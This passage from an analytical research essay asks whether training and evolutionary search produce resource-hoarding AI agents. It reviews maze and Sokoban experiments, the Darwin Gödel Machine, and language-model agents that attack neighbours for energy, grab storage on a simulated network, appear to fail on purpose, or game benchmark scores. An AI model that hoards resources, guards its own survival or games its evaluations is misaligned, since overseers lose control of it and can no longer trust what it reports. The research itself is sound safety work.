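The later version also tries a statistical test for goals. The test compares two explanations for a path through a grid, that it was produced by an agent heading for some square or by a "device", which responds in a fixed way to the cell in front of it. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. Koch and colleagues generated these paths with a program to imitate trained policies. The test would be of limited use for keys. A device senses only one cell, so it cannot have a habit of turning toward a distant key, and the test would probably classify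 a policy with that habit as an agent.

### How rare surplus keys have to be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later rebuilt the task to vary how often extra keys were useless in training. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, agents favoured keys over chests unless about 10 per cent or more of the mazes had surplus keys.

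A short calculation explains why a few such mazes may not be enough. Put returns on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes have surplus keys. An agent that overcollects loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training reliably finds only policies within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, it can settle on the collector whenever

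$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

If overcollecting costs 0.4 in each surplus maze and 5 per cent of mazes have a surplus, the average loss is only 0.02.

A threshold of around 10 per cent can also occur for things that are not useful as a means. The same study found one for a simulated mouse that had learned to go to the corner where cheese usually lay, though the threshold was about 1 per cent for a mouse that followed a dish instead of the cheese. Variation also helped in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

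*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also tested training methods that look for mazes in which the agent does badly. They choose mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a maze $\theta$ and the return that policy $\pi$ obtains there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose an agent spends so much time collecting keys that it opens only one of three chests. If each chest is worth one point, its regret is 2. In a maze where it uses every key, its regret is zero. A program that favours high-regret mazes will therefore train the agent more often in mazes with surplus keys.

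One of these methods, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of its mazes, much as POET does with obstacle courses. When ACCEL used the true best return, it prevented overcollecting even if only one maze in 100,000 started out with surplus keys. It did worse than standard training when the best return was estimated from the agent's highest score so far in that maze. An agent that overcollects rarely opens all the chests by luck, so the estimate is too low and the agent's regret looks small.

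ACCEL trains a single policy on all its mazes, whereas POET can leave a policy that collects in a maze where collecting is best. When a program generates its own mazes, whether surplus gathering persists therefore depends on which mazes the program keeps and whether the same policy has to work in all of them.

### Preferences that outlast training

More recent evidence suggests that trained agents can have consistent preferences in situations their training never covered. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and 96 learned a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276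 pairs.

They gave every object a score and predicted an agent's choices from the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

A difference of 1 means that the agent chooses A about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. An agent that behaved erratically outside its training would not have produced this pattern.

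An agent's liking for a feature could also survive further training. Agents that learned a second goal still valued features of the first, even if the second goal did not share them. An agent trained to fetch keys and later trained on a task without keys might therefore keep some attraction to keys.

These results make it more plausible that the agent has an inner valuation, but a set of approach habits of different strengths would produce the same ranking. Each episode also ended when the agent reached an object, so the agent could not accumulate anything.

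It is also hard to predict which features an agent will use to identify an object. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Koch and colleagues found that colour mattered more for an agent trained to reach a yellow gem, which chose a yellow star over a red gem. An agent that pursues keys might thus pursue other objects of the same shape or colour.

### Looking for plans inside a network

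Researchers can supplement behavioural tests by examining the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers had given it no separate model of the game for predicting the results of its moves. But its network had memory and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move.

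Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself. Since a probe for one square had only 160 parameters, the probes were unlikely to be working out the future moves themselves.

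Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes linking boxes to targets. In some examples the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, its internal plans came to match its later behaviour more closely. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also used probes to find planned box directions inside Sokoban-playing networks.

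A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction to a square where the long route began. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with adding patterns from untrained probes:

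| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the untrained probes in every comparison, although the untrained probes' results varied widely. This is strong evidence that the represented routes affected the agent's behaviour. The finding shows that reward for a task can produce a policy that plans. Hubinger and colleagues had argued for this mainly on theoretical grounds.

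The experiment does not show what the agent valued, because the probes tested for future moves and Sokoban has nothing to collect. In keys and chests, though, similar probes could help distinguish an agent that collects extra keys because it misjudges how many it needs from one that likes keys. A researcher could test whether the network represents that the agent already has enough keys for the remaining chests. If it does, and the agent still detours for another key, the agent is probably not mistaken about how many it needs.

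### Agents trained on many tasks

A policy trained on one kind of maze may learn crude shortcuts that training on a wider range of tasks would remove. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games. The training combined reinforcement learning with a form of selection in which each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the unfamiliar test tasks, which were also impossible for humans.

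Imitation passes on behaviour but not necessarily its cause. If the best agent in one generation gathered surplus keys because it valued them, its imitator might learn only the habit of picking them up. An imitator could also come to value keys when the original agent had only the habit, if valuing them were the easiest way for the new network to reproduce the behaviour.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that can improve at a new task over repeated trials. On 30 hand-written tasks held out of its training, AdA and human players both scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose about as steeply as the humans' or more steeply.

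Both studies judge agents by their scores on tasks. Surplus gathering shows up in a score only if collecting the extra items takes enough time to lower it, and even then the score does not distinguish gathering from other errors. To find out whether broad training removes the tendency, researchers would have to count what the agents pick up and compare it with what each task requires. The closest measure among these experiments is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which calculated the return agents would have earned under a proxy goal, such as one that rewards keys.

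An agent like AdA would be a good subject for the tests that could not be run on the keys-and-chests agent. It could play the same maze ten times, with surplus keys each time. If it gathered all the surplus keys at first but soon learned to leave them, it had probably just assumed they would be useful. If it improved its route in other ways but still made detours for surplus keys, ignorance that they were useless would be a poor explanation for the detours.

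### Gradient training and population search

None of these experiments shows what a search such as MAP-Elites would produce. Koch and colleagues used a gradient method, which calculates how to change each weight of one network to increase its reward, instead of trying random changes.

The difference matters for keys because a gradient method with a critic can reinforce picking up a key before any chest opens. In simplified form, the method strengthens an action by an amount that depends on

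$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V$ is the critic's estimate before and after the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1. If picking up a key earns nothing but raises the estimate from 2.0 to 2.6, then $A$ is about 0.6 and the agent becomes more likely to pick up keys. A search that scores whole lifetimes has no such signal, so a key counts only if it has led to an open chest by the end. The keys-and-chests result may therefore overstate how readily an evolutionary search would produce collectors.

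Evidence from gradient-trained policies may also understate how often search keeps acquisitive ones. Gradient training keeps one policy and continues to correct it, while MAP-Elites can keep a policy that collects resources for a whole run if no higher-scoring policy lands in its cell. POET shares features with both, since it estimates a gradient from whole-lifetime scores but keeps many agents.

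### An experiment that would close the gap

Researchers could test the question directly by running MAP-Elites in a maze with keys and chests. The score would be the number of chests an agent opens, averaged over many mazes, and an agent would not have to spend any resources to be copied. The behaviour descriptor should have as little to do with keys as possible, so it could record how often an agent turns and how long it stays close to walls. The share of the maze an agent visits would be a poor choice, because agents that visit more rooms also find more keys, and the grid might then preserve agents that collect keys.

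The researchers would vary the share of training mazes that contain surplus keys, perhaps using 0, 1 and 10 per cent, and train the same kind of network on the same mazes with a gradient method. They would also need a version in which chests open without keys. Agents in that version would pick up some keys by accident as they explored. Only gathering beyond that level would be evidence that the usefulness of keys had made agents seek them.

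If an agent picks up $K$ keys in a maze with $D$ chests, its surplus is

$$s = \max(0, K - D)$$

With ten keys and three chests, an agent that takes every key has a surplus of seven. But picking up a key on the way to a chest takes almost no effort, so the researchers should also count the extra steps an agent takes to fetch keys it cannot use. They should test every agent in the final grid and repeat the whole search at least ten times. A thousand agents from one grid may all descend from a few ancestors, in which case they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent agents would.

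The agents would need memory, and their observations would have to show how many keys they hold and how many chests remain. After freezing the weights, the researchers could place unopened chests in one direction and surplus keys in the other, with too little time to visit both. An agent that goes for the keys gives up reward to get them. The earlier test with a key dispenser could then distinguish a drive from a habit, as long as the agents had learned to use switches in the training mazes.

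Probes could help resolve the remaining ambiguity. Suppose a probe finds one pattern in the network for "enough keys" and another for "too few keys", and the researchers add the second pattern while the agent holds plenty. An agent that gathers keys only as a means to something else should start looking for more, while an agent that gathers them out of habit, or from a drive that never satiates, would already be gathering and should continue.

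## Evolutionary search over language-model agents

To act as an agent, a language model needs software that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Some recent searches vary this software but keep the model's weights fixed, so every candidate is a different program that calls the same model. Each candidate therefore starts with whatever the model learned from human writing. If the search produces an acquisitive agent, its acquisitiveness may come entirely from that earlier learning rather than from selection.

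### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented search of this kind. The title refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks.

The search starts with one agent, which consists of a fixed model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views, creates and overwrites files. The program then repeats this cycle:

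1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In a MAP-Elites archive, candidates compete for cells. Here every working agent keeps its place, even if it scores worse than its parent. If agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

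$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so the search is about a tenth as likely to choose it. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the search is about equally likely to choose either agent.

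According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), on one benchmark the search sometimes works from a general goal, such as handling empty answers or randomness in the agent's results, instead of a failed task. When it does use a failed task, o1 sees the hidden test results but has instructions not to tailor its proposal to that task.

That benchmark, SWE-bench, tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software. Each new agent gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it passes the first stage, and the strongest get 200. Over 80 cycles, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It reached only 39 per cent when the original agent made all the edits, and 23 per cent when the search kept only the latest working agent.

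The search is non-acquisitive by the definition used for the maze, because the score counts solved tasks, the formula for choosing parents has no term for resources, and the experimenters pay for each copy.

### Code, prompts and the model

An acquisitive tendency could be in the agent's code, its prompts or the model. Something like a habit, such as a rule that always runs a task ten times, would most likely be in the code. A prompt could produce something closer to a drive. For example, with a prompt to secure as much computing power as possible, the model could pursue that aim in ways that nobody had written into the code. The search cannot change the model, but it can change the prompts and code that determine which of the model's tendencies appear.

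Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests suggest a way to separate what a search has built into an agent's code from what depends on the underlying model. They ran the best agent's code with models that the search had not used. On SWE-bench, the evolved code raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent and that of o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent, so much of what the search had found was in the code. On Polyglot, a second benchmark, the evolved code added only a little over one percentage point to the scores of two new models, so some improvements depend on the model or the task.

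An experimenter could test where acquisitiveness comes from by running the original and the evolved agent code with each of two models and measuring how much computing power each combination uses on tasks it has already solved. If the evolved code used more than the original with both models, the search would be responsible for the excess, but if the excess depended on which model was used, the agent would have inherited it from the model. The archive still contains the first agent, so this comparison requires no new search.

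### More attempts and no price on them

Evolved agents use more computing power. Zhang and colleagues report that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

One change in the best agent's ancestry allowed up to three attempts at a task. The agent tries again only if its answer is empty or changes nothing but test files. Later versions make several attempts and have a model choose among them. The search also produced tools that view selected lines of a file and replace short pieces of text. These may save computing power, since the original tool could only show or overwrite whole files.

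The retry rule has a fixed trigger and a fixed limit, and it does nothing once the agent has an acceptable answer, so it is not a drive. The agents can use more computing power than a task needs, but they cannot save any for the next task.

Still, the score puts no price on overspending. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the agent can recognise a correct answer. An agent that always makes $k$ attempts then solves a fraction

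$$1-0.7^k$$

of its tasks. Three attempts solve about 66 per cent and ten solve about 97 per cent. The twentieth attempt adds only 0.03 percentage points, which a test of 60 tasks could not detect. Selection would push the number of attempts up at first, then stop affecting it, but would never push it down. If each attempt cost the agent 0.05 of a task, the best number would be six.

This corresponds to a cost $c$ of almost zero in the earlier formula for surplus keys. Each run did have a strict time limit, which caps resource use but does not lead agents to use less than the cap allows.

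Attempts may also increase for reasons other than selection, because o1 proposes the changes and they are not random. Its instructions are to improve coding ability, with no mention of cost, and to avoid endless loops because these can leave an agent stuck. The goal of dealing with randomness makes repeated attempts a likely proposal. In the Price equation, the resulting increase would fall under the second term, which covers changes made in copying, and it could occur even if the program chose parents at random. An experimenter could check by comparing how often o1 proposes more attempts with how often agents containing such changes become parents.

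The total cost of a search is a poor measure of how acquisitive its agents became, because it also depends on how much testing they received. The full search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the two reduced versions cost about $10,000 each. But 51 per cent of the full search's new agents could edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the reduced versions, so more of them went on to the longer tests.

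Zhang and colleagues also documented gaming of the score, in which an agent scored well without solving the underlying problem.

### Related systems

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as a combination of model-written code, automatic evaluation and evolutionary search. Zhang and colleagues list it among systems in which a model proposes new solutions in code. A solution to a mathematical problem is usually not an agent, so it has no opportunity to acquire anything. Acquisitiveness becomes possible when the evolving program itself acts in the world, as a coding agent does.

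Several newer systems change how the search chooses parents or edits them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). This kind of measure could directly reward traits that help later generations, as surplus keys might help a maze agent's offspring explore. It is an open question whether extra tools or memory play that role in coding agents.

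*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) addresses another limitation of earlier systems, which usually base each edit on one agent's record of one task. It instead compares several agents that attempted the same task. Such comparisons could reveal waste, for example if one agent needed ten attempts where another needed two, but they would reduce it only if something led the editing model to act on the difference.

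*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also modify how they make modifications. A hand-written rule chooses parents in the main experiments, but the paper includes preliminary results on letting the system improve that rule. If agents could change the rule freely, a search that started out non-acquisitive might become acquisitive. For example, an edit that favoured agents with more tools or memory would make resources a criterion for choosing parents, even though no person had added that criterion.

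### What the model brings with it

Language models can act acquisitively without outer search. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and it died when it ran out. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but did not give the agents a goal of surviving.

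In one test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran it with the ordinary prompt and with one that presented the situation as a game. In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure that lay beyond lethal poison.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
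| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

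The results of the two tests also do not suggest a single survival instinct. An agent with a strong general drive to survive should protect itself in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of ordinary trials, yet it usually avoided the poison.

Other runs come closer to testing whether agents stop when they have enough. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could not reproduce further, they mostly stopped moving, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Exploring is not the same as gathering more energy, but the difference shows that models can respond differently to having enough. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, while a minority built up much larger reserves first.

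Masumori and Ikegami attribute these behaviours to survival-oriented rules of thumb that models learn in pretraining. This explanation is plausible because the experiment did not select among different agents, but they did not compare models with different training data. The effect of the word "game" suggests that the behaviour depends partly on what kind of story the prompt suggests to the model.

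In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved from a simulated world to the internet. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, gave them memory and online accounts, and charged every language-model call against a budget. An agent that spent its whole budget counted as dead. The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. When frequent overnight wake-ups used up most of one agent's daily budget, the experimenters lengthened the time between wake-ups, and the agent rewrote its self-description as a message to the self that would wake next.

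None of the agents earned enough to replace its starting balance of $600, so the experimenters began to pay a basic income of $15 a day. One agent eventually sold a book of its essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues observed no attempts to seize resources, but people monitored the agents and could stop any of them. The agents were therefore unlike the unsupervised, self-copying systems that Boudry and Friederich think might go feral.

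Masumori and colleagues had also removed the original prompt's instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power, and had told the agents that they were artificial life. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, but other parts of the system changed too, and the researchers say they cannot cleanly separate emergence from the effect of the new description.

Both studies matter for premise 3, the claim that a general drive is an easy way to produce useful gathering. A search that starts from a network with random weights has to build such a drive from nothing. With a language model, it may only need to find a phrase that brings out a tendency the model already has, or delete a sentence that suppresses one. An agent that can rewrite its own prompts could easily make either edit. The edit would spread only if it raised the score, and there is little reason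 to expect that on a coding benchmark.

### Selection for storage space

In the Darwin Gödel Machine the model stays fixed. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, let selection change the model itself. They gave a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, access to a simulated computer network. The model explored the network, listed strategies for gaining storage space and wrote code to carry them out. If an attempt $\tau$ changed the available storage by $\Delta R(\tau)$, the program kept the record of that attempt for training when

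$$\Delta R(\tau) > 0$$

After collecting about 4,500 records, Dodgson and colleagues trained a new version of the model on them and repeated the process. They ran three lineages for thirteen versions each. The first version in each lineage was the untrained model. All three used all their earlier data up to version 5, and then their training rules diverged. The figures are the average share of total space that each version freed in separate tests:

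| Lineage | Training data after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | Nearly all earlier data | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The three most recent sets | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | The three most successful sets | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Training made Terese better at gaining storage. The skill carried over to a Windows-based system, where Terese's last version freed 15.7 per cent of the space and the untrained model freed 3.6 per cent.

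This search has an acquisitive objective, because it keeps the behaviour that gained storage. The prompt also gave the model the overall goal of finding and freeing up space for future backups. The experiment therefore cannot show that a drive to acquire emerges without being prompted. Dodgson and colleagues also did not test whether the trained models valued storage. They could do so by removing the goal from the prompt, setting an unrelated task and checking whether the model still took over disk space.

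Much of the improvement may come from better coding, since a model whose code runs more often will free more space even if its goals haven't changed. Between Terese's first and second versions, the share of space freed during data collection rose from 2.5 to 11.1 per cent, while the share of its code that ran successfully rose from 21 to 77 per cent.

Dodgson and colleagues claim more than these results support. They say that their method makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, and that strategies which exploit the reward without helping the agent persist will eliminate themselves. But no experiment compared the method with a conventional reward or offered the model a way to exploit the measure. When a model made the simulated network unusable, the program generated a new network. Katalin's lineage also continued after its performance collapsed. The model's survival did not depend on storage,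 which determined only which records survived.

The paper attributes Katalin's collapse to its training rule, but that is hard to establish with only one lineage per rule. Terese was already freeing twice as much space as Miri at version 5, before their rules differed, so chance alone can produce large gaps between lineages.

In later versions of Terese and Katalin, the model's code never worked on the first attempt during data collection, though most of it eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to fail on purpose because error messages contain useful information.

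The copying rule offers a simpler explanation. A run without errors produces three training records: one for exploration, one for strategy and one for the final code. Each correction adds another record, up to six extra, and every record from a successful run receives the same credit. A run with six corrections therefore contributes three times as many records to the next model's training as a clean run that gains the same storage. Selection would favour runs that fail at first, even if the model learned nothing from the error messages. Dodgson and colleagues could test this by giving every successful run the same total weight in training.

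### Warnings about open-ended AI

Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark may leave out properties people want, such as safety, and that a self-improving system could then amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. They cite Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) on the particular safety concerns of systems that improve in an open-ended way, and works including Sheth and colleagues' *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) for the concern that self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand or control.

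These warnings concern unpredictability and loss of oversight. An agent that nobody understands might hoard computing power, waste it or use very little, and the warnings give no reason to expect one outcome over another. Hendrycks does predict power-seeking, but he attributes it to competition among companies and users rather than to the workings of an archive.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with limited network access. They suggest adding safety properties to the criteria the search uses to evaluate agents. To address surplus use of computing power, the evaluation could penalize each attempt, or test agents on tasks where their first answer is already correct and measure how much computing power they use afterwards.
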